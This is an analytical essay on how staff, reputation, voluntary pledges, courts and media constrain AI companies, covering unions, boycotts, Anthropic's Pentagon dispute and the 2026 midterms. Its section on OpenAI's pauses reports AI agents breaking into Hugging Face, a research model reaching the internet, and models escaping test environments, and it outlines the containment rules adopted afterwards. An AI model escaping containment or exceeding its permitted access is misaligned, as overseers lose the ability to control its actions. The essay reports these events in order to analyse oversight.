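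Recognition would be much more durable than a petition, because a British employer normally can't apply to end it for three years. But it may not let staff refuse work on certain military projects, as organisers want. DeepMind argues that the union can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and British law largely supports this. A union that wins recognition through the committee can insist on talks about pay, hours and holidays, but Google would have to agree to discuss anything else. A strike over Google's choice of customers might also lack legal protection, because the law protects strikers in disputes about their own work.

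A recognised union could still help indirectly. It would provide staff with representatives, legal advice and a way to organise that does not depend on a few people risking their careers. To keep researchers it needs, Google might then agree to give staff the right to refuse particular projects, even though the law does not require it.

### Pay, shares and visas

Competition for top researchers has become much fiercer since Belfield wrote. In 2025 Meta offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing people and has not had layoffs in years. Researchers in such high demand can criticise their employer fairly safely, but they are only a small part of the workforce.

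Technical staff receive much of their pay in shares, which discourages them from supporting anything that would lower the company's value. Employees who can't yet sell their shares also have a reason to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, though he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the policy within days of it becoming public. A stock-market listing could have the opposite effect, because staff who have sold their shares can afford to leave.

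Immigration rules make protest riskier for many researchers in the United States. A person on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, normally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Stricter rules can also help foreign staff already in the country. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications, mostly for people abroad, which made those staff more expensive to replace.

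### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws help staff reveal what a company is doing, but they do not give staff a right to refuse the work. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. But its main protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer who notices a problem in another team's work may not qualify. Since August 2026, EU rules against retaliation have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

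British law stops an employer from using a contract to block certain disclosures in the public interest, so DeepMind's lifelong clause can't prevent every disclosure. But the law covers wrongdoing such as crimes and dangers to health and safety, and it protects disclosures to a regulator more readily than disclosures to a newspaper. It gives little help to a researcher who only thinks that a legal military contract is immoral.

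These protections are likely to last longer than most staff victories because they are statutes. One person can also use them alone, whereas a petition or strike needs hundreds. A whistleblower still depends on someone such as a regulator, court or journalist to act on the information.

### Will automation end staff power?

Technical staff have power mainly because they are hard to replace, and AI could change that. AI systems now write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research. Belfield expected researchers to keep their power as long as companies could not easily replace them, but assumed that the replacements would be people. A company that can give the same work to AI agents has less to fear from a strike. Automation may also shrink the workforce, leaving fewer people to notice a problem or object to it. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's organisers want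 a union before the company can call its researchers replaceable.

The opposite argument is that automation makes the remaining experts more valuable. Somebody still has to choose what the agents work on, judge whether their results are right and decide whether a new model is safe to use. As the agents do more, each of these decisions affects more work. Liguori argues that models like Gemini and Claude need constant maintenance, so their developers could not withstand a strike.

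Which argument is right depends on whether the AI systems can work without the staff. Suppose people do a fifth of a company's research, AI systems do the rest, and 30% of the staff walk out. If the AI systems can continue without them, the company loses 30% of a fifth, or 6%, of its research output. If every project needs a member of staff to direct and check it, and those who stay have no spare time, the company loses about 30%, however much of the code AI writes.

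Power may also become concentrated in a very small group. If only 50 people can do the directing and checking, 15 resignations would have the same effect as a walkout by 30% of a large workforce, and 15 people can agree on a plan more easily. But management can win over 15 people with money or promotions, or choose them for their loyalty in the first place. A small group is also less likely to include someone who objects.

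A few experts probably still matter a great deal, since companies would hardly pay such large sums for researchers they expected to replace within months. The high pay may not last, though, because companies have a strong incentive to automate the most expensive work, including directing and checking AI agents. Ordinary engineers are already in a weaker position, as the Google petition about layoffs suggests.

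Staff may keep their access to information longer than their ability to stop work. Companies increasingly use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can test them, so employees are often the only people who can see what those models do. A company that automated all its research would still need people to watch the systems. Those people could report what they saw, but only if the company gave them enough access to understand the work and they had somewhere safe to take the information.

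## When do reputation and public promises hold a company to its course?

An employee who reveals that an AI company has broken a promise changes little unless people outside the company react. Reputation constrains a company when someone can see what it does and the people who care about its conduct can withhold something it needs, such as business, labor, capital or goodwill.

A company has a financial reason to keep a safety promise when the expected loss from breaking it exceeds the cost of keeping it. Suppose that keeping the promise would delay a model and cost the developer $300 million, while getting caught breaking it would cost $1 billion in lost customers. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the expected loss is $200 million, so breaking the promise is cheaper. Raising that chance to 50% raises the expected loss to $500 million and makes keeping the promise cheaper. Whistleblowers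 and auditors can therefore give a company more reason to keep its promises by making exposure more likely, even if nobody's opinion of the company changes. This works only if customers would leave when they learned of a broken promise.

The 1960 lunch-counter sit-ins in Greensboro, North Carolina, met every condition. Everyone could see that Woolworth's refused to serve Black customers at its counter, and the protests drove shoppers away. A manager put the cost at about $200,000 and said the year's profits had halved. The store agreed to integrate.

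Reputation is a weaker check on AI safety. A business that pays for ChatGPT or Claude can't see how the developer tested the model, and most of the people an accident could harm are not customers.

### What boycotts and protests do to companies

Protests usually do modest damage to a company's share price. Daily share prices are available for 342 protests against listed American companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. From 20 trading days before a protest to five days after it, the target's shares returned about 1 percentage point less than expected from the wider market's movements. Leaving out protests that coincided with other major company news, such as layoffs or a lawsuit, shrinks the gap to 0.4 points. Even that may overstate the effect, because whatever provoked the protest could itself have lowered the share price.

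Protests about workers or consumers lowered the target's share price by about 4 to 5.5 points more than protests about other subjects did, probably because investors worried that the company would lose staff or sales. Each extra paragraph about a protest in the Times added a tenth of a point to the drop. Neither the number of protesters nor a call for a boycott made a measurable difference.

A fall in a company's share price matters to campaigners only if it leads to concessions. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) used newspaper reports of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005 to study why some targets gave in. Boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of media attention, especially if the company had already suffered attacks on its reputation and falling sales. King (2011) notes that researchers think tactics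 such as boycotts work mainly by disrupting the target's resources and routines.

Earlier publicity can also protect a company. In the share-price data, companies that the Times had written about often in the previous year lost less value when activists protested, perhaps because investors felt they already knew those companies. This fits King's finding if earlier damage, rather than fame, weakens a company. Frontier developers are famous and their sales are growing fast, so on this evidence they are poor targets for a boycott.

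Campaigners do better when government action or close media scrutiny adds to the pressure on a company, as it did in long campaigns against highly visible American companies in the 1990s and early 2000s. Boycotts can also weaken a company's instrumental power, because boycotted companies give less to political candidates and candidates return more of their donations.

### The Facebook boycott of 2020

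In June 2020 American civil rights groups, including the NAACP and the Anti-Defamation League, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July to press it to do more about hate speech. More than 1,000 companies joined, and large advertisers such as Coca-Cola and Starbucks also paused their spending. Facebook lost 8% of its market value, about $56 billion, on the day Unilever announced that it would stop advertising there.

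The boycott barely affected Facebook's revenue, which was $21.5 billion in the third quarter of 2020, 22% higher than a year earlier. The company had more than 8 million advertisers, most of them small businesses with few good alternatives during the pandemic. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told staff in leaked remarks that he expected the boycotters to return soon and would not change policy over a small percentage of revenue.

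Facebook still made some concessions. It banned more kinds of hateful advertising, began labelling posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy, and agreed to an outside audit of its controls for advertisers. In October it banned Holocaust denial. Besides the boycott, Facebook was under pressure from a critical civil rights audit and a presidential election.

By 2025 Zuckerberg most needed to please a different audience. In January, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Facebook's parent company, Meta, loosened its rules on hateful speech about immigration and gender. It also ended its American fact-checking programme, which predated the boycott. It kept its ban on Holocaust denial. Meta's revenue had nearly doubled since 2020, so advertisers had even less chance of stopping the changes.

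Organising another boycott had also become riskier. In August 2024 Elon Musk's X sued an advertising industry group that set common standards on harmful content, calling its work an illegal boycott. The group closed within days, saying it could not afford to fight the lawsuit.

### What AI companies promised

Seven companies made eight safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and eight more companies had signed by September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) summarises them as duties to make products safe before release, secure models, and earn public trust. The first version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The companies meant the commitments to last only until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

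*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies, including Apple, which signed later. The average score was only a little over 50%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. However, the scores rely on public evidence, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail. A zero therefore shows only that outsiders cannot check whether the company kept its promise, but that is enough to make reputation a weak way to enforce it.

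The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were stricter. Each company promised to say which risks it would consider intolerable, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level, and to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon met the deadline. xAI published a draft in time but did not finish it until August.

Most of the large developers published a framework, which is not surprising, since publishing one is easy to check and requires fairly little of them. They have been less reliable about keeping promises that require more.

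| Promise | What happened | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of the compute it had secured so far for long-term safety research | Closed the team in May 2024; former staff said it never got the compute | Wanted to spread the work across the company |
| Google, 2023: publish a report on each significant new model | Published its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after release, in April 2025 | Called the first release experimental |
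| OpenAI, 2023: treat mass persuasion as a severe risk to test for | Removed it from the framework in April 2025 | Would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead |
| Anthropic, 2023: stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind | Dropped in February 2026 | Stopping alone would not help if competitors continued |
| Anthropic: no use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Kept so far | Surveillance threatens democracy; AI is too unreliable for such weapons |

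### Why developers rewrite their safety frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protection. OpenAI promised to admit any such change publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, but OpenAI itself would judge whether these conditions were met.

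Anthropic made its security promise easier to keep in May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model. It narrowed its framework so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It still kept the demanding part of the promise by applying the rest of the standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure that the model was dangerous enough to need it.

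The February 2026 revision went much further. It dropped Anthropic's 2023 promise not to train models beyond what its safety measures could handle. Anthropic now sets public safety goals, publishes regular risk reports and accepts some outside review. It would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that dangerous capabilities had proved harder to measure than expected. The new version is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic promised in Seoul.

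There is a reasonable case for these revisions. A developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, and outsiders could learn more from regular risk reports than from a threshold that nobody knows how to measure. But a developer was always most likely to need to stop during a close race, which is when Anthropic decided that the promise no longer made sense. Neither company appears to have lost many customers over the changes, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter.

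Even the state laws that make frameworks binding let developers weaken those frameworks. Google likewise ended its pledge not to build AI weapons by deleting it.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon

Two days after Anthropic published its weaker framework, it refused to give up a different promise. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) rejected its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He argued that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons, though he did not object to them in principle. He also warned that the government can legally buy Americans' location and browsing records, which AI could combine into a detailed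 picture of anyone's life.

The department replied that it had no intention of doing either. Fortune (2026) noted that the dispute could depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". Anthropic complained that the department's proposed compromise included legal language that would let the department ignore the limits whenever it liked.

The department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies, to force the company to drop the limits. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

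| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses the department's terms |
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Claude; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces the supply chain designation |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California blocks most of the measures for the time being |
| April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation, made under another law |
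| 27 August | Lin rules that the designation before her was illegal |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation by 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Refusing the contract cost Anthropic at most $200 million, about four days of its revenue in the first quarter. The designation was much more dangerous, because it threatened sales to every company that also works for the military. Anthropic told the court that more than 100 business customers had raised concerns, and that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. An investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. also dropped a planned investment worth hundreds of millions.

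The public reaction helped Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, the day after the designation. Many people deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had just signed its own Pentagon deal. Within days OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance to that deal, and Sam Altman admitted the original had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI's head of robotics hardware resigned.

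These reactions probably made it easier for Anthropic to hold out, but they can't explain the refusal because they came after it. Amodei may simply have believed what he wrote. The company also had commercial reasons to refuse. Many of its researchers had joined because of its reputation for safety, and a fatal error by an autonomous weapon would have been disastrous for the company.

The two promises that came up that week also differed in how well reputation could protect them. Anyone could understand Anthropic's refusal to allow two named uses, and the Pentagon itself was publicizing it. The other promise was harder to check, because very few people could judge whether Anthropic's safety measures had fallen behind its models. Keeping it could also have meant giving up the frontier, a far greater loss than a military contract.

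### What the courts decided

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

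The appeals court took nearly the opposite view of the parallel designation. The majority said the department had enough evidence to think that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News reports.

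The majority's reasoning is bad for anyone who wants reputation to restrain AI companies. A developer earns trust by showing it will enforce its limits even against a powerful customer, but under this ruling the same behaviour can help the government justify excluding the developer. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

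Anthropic may still win. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from one designation, but the other remains in force.

A win in court would not bring back the military's business, because no court can make the Pentagon buy Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that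 he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The change took about seven months, though, and Sankar had a reason to make it sound easy, because Palantir sells the system that Claude was part of.

Anthropic kept its promise but gave up its influence over how the military uses AI. That influence was limited even while the military was using Claude. In June a journalist asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude there, and that such a use would not have broken Anthropic's restrictions.

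### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026, though no customer or government is known to have demanded it. On 18 August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

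OpenAI (2026) set out the rules that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk*:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers.
- A central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.
- Staff must write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough.
- A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release.

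OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to pause. A model that escapes its test environment can expose company secrets or damage someone else's systems, and OpenAI might have to pay for the damage. Escapes also make test results less trustworthy. The pauses were short, and one covered only part of the company's training, so they were a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended stop Anthropic had once promised.

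The law probably added to the pressure without requiring a pause. Attorneys general were already questioning OpenAI, and the European Commission had just gained the power to fine developers. A company in that position wants to be able to show a judge that it acted quickly, though California still sued.

Concern for its reputation explains why OpenAI publicized its pauses in training better than it explains why it paused. OpenAI could have stopped training quietly, but the Hugging Face break-in was already public, and OpenAI's business customers needed a reason to keep trusting its agents with their own systems. The company had much less reputational reason to reveal incidents that nobody outside had noticed, and it had not publicly disclosed most of the cases in which it lost control of agents during testing.

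The new rules should be somewhat harder to abandon than a written pledge, because engineers would have to reconnect training systems to the internet and colleagues would notice. But OpenAI can still change the rules without asking anyone, and outsiders cannot see whether staff follow them. OpenAI will be most tempted to relax them when a competitor releases a better model while one of its own is waiting for review. Its 2025 framework already made an exception for a situation much like this one.

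## How lasting is influence through media and public opinion?

News coverage can force an AI company to explain itself within days, as it did with OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. But most stories fade within weeks, so a company can often wait them out. Media attention has lasting effects mainly when officials, courts or voters act on it before it fades.

### How coverage sets the agenda

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. It differs from persuasion because people can start to care about an issue without changing their opinion on it. McCombs and Shaw tested the idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which two or three things the government should concentrate on. They ranked the issues by how often voters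 named them, and again by how much coverage they received in the newspapers, magazines and television news those voters used. The two rankings were nearly identical.

Most later comparisons of this kind give a correlation of at least 0.5, according to McCombs, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation can't show whether coverage or public concern came first, since editors also cover what their audience already cares about. Experiments are better evidence. In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues showed volunteers altered newscasts for a week, and those who saw extra stories about weak American defences came to rate defence as a more important problem.

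Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) reviewed scores of studies and found that media coverage had the strongest effects for issues that most people don't experience directly, such as foreign policy. People notice a higher electricity bill on their own, but they would not notice that a model had deceived its testers. Public concern about that kind of risk therefore depends much more on coverage, and on whoever can influence it.

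### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages, which work roughly like this:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public has not noticed.
2. A crisis alarms people, who expect a quick solution.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost.
4. They gradually lose interest.
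5. The problem enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention", in a phrase of Downs's that Cahn quotes, with occasional revivals.

Downs expected only some issues to follow this path, those in which a problem hurts a minority of people and comes from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few. AI fits this description fairly well, since most people have not suffered an AI accident and more than a billion use the technology.

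The cycle can still leave government agencies behind. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* finds that governments create and reorganise agencies most when public concern peaks or just after. Downs expected such bodies to outlive the interest that produced them. President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency in December 1970, eight months after the first Earth Day, and it still exists.

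People can also keep supporting a cause after it stops being one of their main concerns. A review in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, covered a decade of polls and found that Americans had largely stopped listing pollution among the biggest problems but still supported protecting the environment.

### Does business lose when the public is watching?

In a 2011 book, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that the power of business falls as an issue's salience rises, meaning as the public notices and cares about it more. *Quiet politics*, a review on the blog Understanding Society, describes his evidence, which comes mainly from rules on hostile takeovers, where a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes.

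Culpepper compared takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The rules differed widely, but in each country the managers of large companies got the rules they preferred, often against substantial political opposition. The party in power did not explain the results. Voters took little interest, legislators and reporters deferred to managers' expertise, and managers sat on the committees that wrote the rules. In 1997, for example, a former chief executive led a Dutch committee on corporate governance that had no union members. Dutch companies mostly ignored its 40 voluntary recommendations and kept their takeover defences.

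Executive pay is easier for voters to understand and resent than takeovers are. In 2013, 67.9% of Swiss voters backed a proposal against "fat-cat" salaries that business had opposed (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*). The comparison suggests that public attention may matter, but limiting a few executives' pay also threatens a company less than letting someone else buy it.

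Morgan and Ibsen add that people construct salience through scandals, campaigns and the complaints of those who lose from private deals. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults listed Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, yet within a few years Brexit dominated the country's politics. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepts much of this but thinks voters in most places care more or less permanently about some subjects, such as income tax.

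Businesses can also win political fights that attract wide public attention. Swiss companies defeated a higher inheritance tax by warning that it would drive away investment. German banks got EU capital rules loosened by persuading small firms that their own loans were at risk. The same approach failed in the Brexit referendum, where opponents dismissed companies' warnings as "Project Fear". The AI industry's warnings about jobs and pensions could either persuade the public or be dismissed in the same way.

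Populist anger is also hard to direct at a particular target. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks while keeping its deals with German carmakers. An American politician could similarly attack data centres, which voters can see, and leave model training alone.

### Cambridge Analytica, 2018

The Guardian reported in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge, but few people noticed. On 17 March 2018 the Observer, the Guardian's sister paper, and the New York Times published a fuller account from a former employee, Christopher Wylie. By then Donald Trump, whose campaign had hired the firm, was president, and the story became a worldwide scandal. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz that also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that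 the firm might have obtained data on up to 87 million people.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Facebook's shares fall about 18% in ten days |
| April 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg testifies to Congress for about ten hours over two days |
| May 2018 | Cambridge Analytica closes; Facebook's shares regain their earlier price |
| June 2018 | California passes a consumer privacy law |
| July 2019 | The FTC fines Facebook $5 billion and imposes a 20-year privacy order |
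| July 2022 | A House committee approves a federal privacy bill by 53–2, but it never gets a floor vote |

The fine was a record for a privacy case, but it equalled only about a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The 20-year order will probably matter longer, because the FTC can act against the company for breaking it. The FTC could act without a new law because Facebook was already under a 2012 privacy order, which the agency said the company had violated.

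California acted quickly because a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had already collected enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the ballot. Facebook stopped funding the campaign against it a few weeks after the scandal broke. Legislators then passed their own version in exchange for Mactaggart withdrawing his.

Congress had no such deadline and still has not passed a general privacy law. Members spent years arguing over whether a federal law should override California's and whether individuals could sue. Lobbyists follow such details closely, but most voters don't. This sequence fits Culpepper's theory well, since Facebook made concessions while people were angry and faced much less pressure from Congress afterwards. The lesson for AI safety advocates is to have a bill, a ballot measure or an official with existing powers ready before a scandal.

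### AI's public standing since 2023

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question about AI in daily life since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited was 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. It then stayed near that level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

Two open letters came out during that jump in public concern. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The letters don't fully explain the change in opinion, because ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and people were trying it for themselves. No developer paused in response, but public concern lasted after the news coverage ended.

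Politicians and executives then talked more about a race with China. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Trump's AI plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*. Describing AI as a race gave officials a reason to reject rules, but it did not persuade most of the public. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. In 2018, long before ChatGPT, researchers at Oxford had found that 82% thought AI should be carefully managed.

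Americans are less united on what to do. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% preferred a pause.

Public opinion of AI worsened in 2026, especially about data centres. That year, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026). In September 2025, 44% said they would welcome a data centre nearby (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026, seven in ten opposed one in their community (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). The two data-centre polls used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much opinion changed.

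AI also became a higher priority for voters. In September 2026, 16% of Americans named it as a policy priority, more than double the share in December 2025 (Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). AI was still far behind jobs and the cost of living.

### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major one, according to Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). Together these give the widely quoted total of 56%. Surveys that asked about the election in other ways got much lower numbers. The table includes two of them, from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

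| Poll | What it measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres as a factor in the vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres as a factor | About 25% crucial | Lundry |
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote | 57% a lot or some | Lundry |
| TrueDot, other half | Whether those positions influenced the vote at all | 33% yes | Lundry |
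| NBC poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres | Reason |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's vote | 1% AI | Mills |

The NBC and AP results show nearly the same share of people calling the issue crucial. The 56% looks large partly because people could call several issues major factors. In the same exit poll, about 90% called government corruption a major factor and 89% called the cost of living one.

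TrueDot's experiment shows how much wording matters. The firm split its respondents at random, so the 24-point difference almost certainly arose because one half were first given the chance to say that data centres had no influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but random assignment makes the comparison hard to dismiss. If NBC's question inflated its answers by the same proportion, its 56% would fall to about 32%.

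The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, so we can't tell from it how many people voted because of AI safety. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centres, 23% chose electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. A company could address the most common concern by paying for its own power stations, without changing how it tests models.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) finds that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Newsweek counts 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI "boosters". But Republicans in Congress generally favoured data centres, so many of the losers would have been boosters even if voters had ignored the issue. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't,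 perhaps because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres.

Politicians responded to the anger anyway. The new governors of Ohio, Georgia and Texas had all promised to pause construction, according to *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that all three are Democrats who ended long Republican control of the office. They will hold office for four years, even if voters have lost interest by the summer.

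Voters may also accept AI regulation even if it doesn't decide their vote. Mills reports that when people in the Cygnal survey were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician who regulates AI therefore takes little risk with voters but can't expect much reward either. That leaves room for donors to influence the decision, although *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into wins.

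### Who controls the channels?

| Channel | Who can end the influence | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a social platform or news outlet | The owner, by selling; the audience, by leaving | Years |
| Licensing deals with publishers | Either side, when the contract ends | A few years |
| Grants for journalism | The funder | The length of the grant, plus whatever expertise reporters gain |
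| Paid influencers and advertising | Whoever pays | Days or weeks |
| Chatbots that answer questions about news | The developer; users, by switching | Years, if people keep relying on them |

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for $44 billion, renamed it X and later combined it with xAI. He can therefore influence what hundreds of millions of people read about his own AI company and its competitors. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users of X to either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, probably because people kept following accounts that it had shown them. Some of a platform's influence may therefore remain after users turn its algorithm off.

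People with large stakes in AI also own traditional news outlets. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owns the Washington Post. David Ellison, the son of Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison, took control of CBS's parent company in 2025 with his father's backing, while Oracle was building data centres for OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, an online talk show about technology, and said its hosts would keep their editorial independence.

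Ownership does not guarantee favourable coverage. CBS News reported in November that large majorities of voters opposed data centres. Readers can also punish an owner who interferes openly, as when more than 250,000 people cancelled their Washington Post subscriptions in 2024 after Bezos stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris. But he kept the paper, and a rich owner can absorb such losses for years. Ownership is therefore durable and hard to contest. It may affect coverage of AI, but that effect is hard to measure.

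Developers pay to use publishers' articles under licensing deals. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A publisher that depends on this money has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer before the contract is renewed. So far, publishers have shown little sign of deferring to developers. The Atlantic published an article that called its own agreement with OpenAI a "devil's bargain", and the New York Times licensed its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI.

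Philanthropists with views about AI pay for some of the reporting on it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms, has received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety research. In 2023, OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Editors can protect their independence by refusing to let funders see or approve stories, but funders still influence which subjects get a full-time reporter. A reporter who learns to read a safety framework keeps that skill after the grant ends, so the effects of this funding may last longer than those of advertising.

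Paid persuasion fades fastest. In 2006, researchers persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to vary its television advertising at random across the state. The advertisements raised Perry's support, but the effect had almost disappeared a week later. Both sides of the AI debate now pay online creators. Wired reported in 2026 that Build American AI, a group linked to the super PAC Leading the Future, was paying influencers to promote American AI and warn about Chinese AI. The Future of Life Institute funds creators who make videos about AI's dangers. Either side would have to keep paying to maintain the effect, although a campaign run in the week before a vote may not need a lasting effect.

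Chatbots give developers a more direct way to influence what people know. In early 2025, 7% of people in a 48-country survey by the Reuters Institute used one for news each week, and 15% of those under 25 did. Later that year, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 chatbot answers about news and found a significant problem in 45%.

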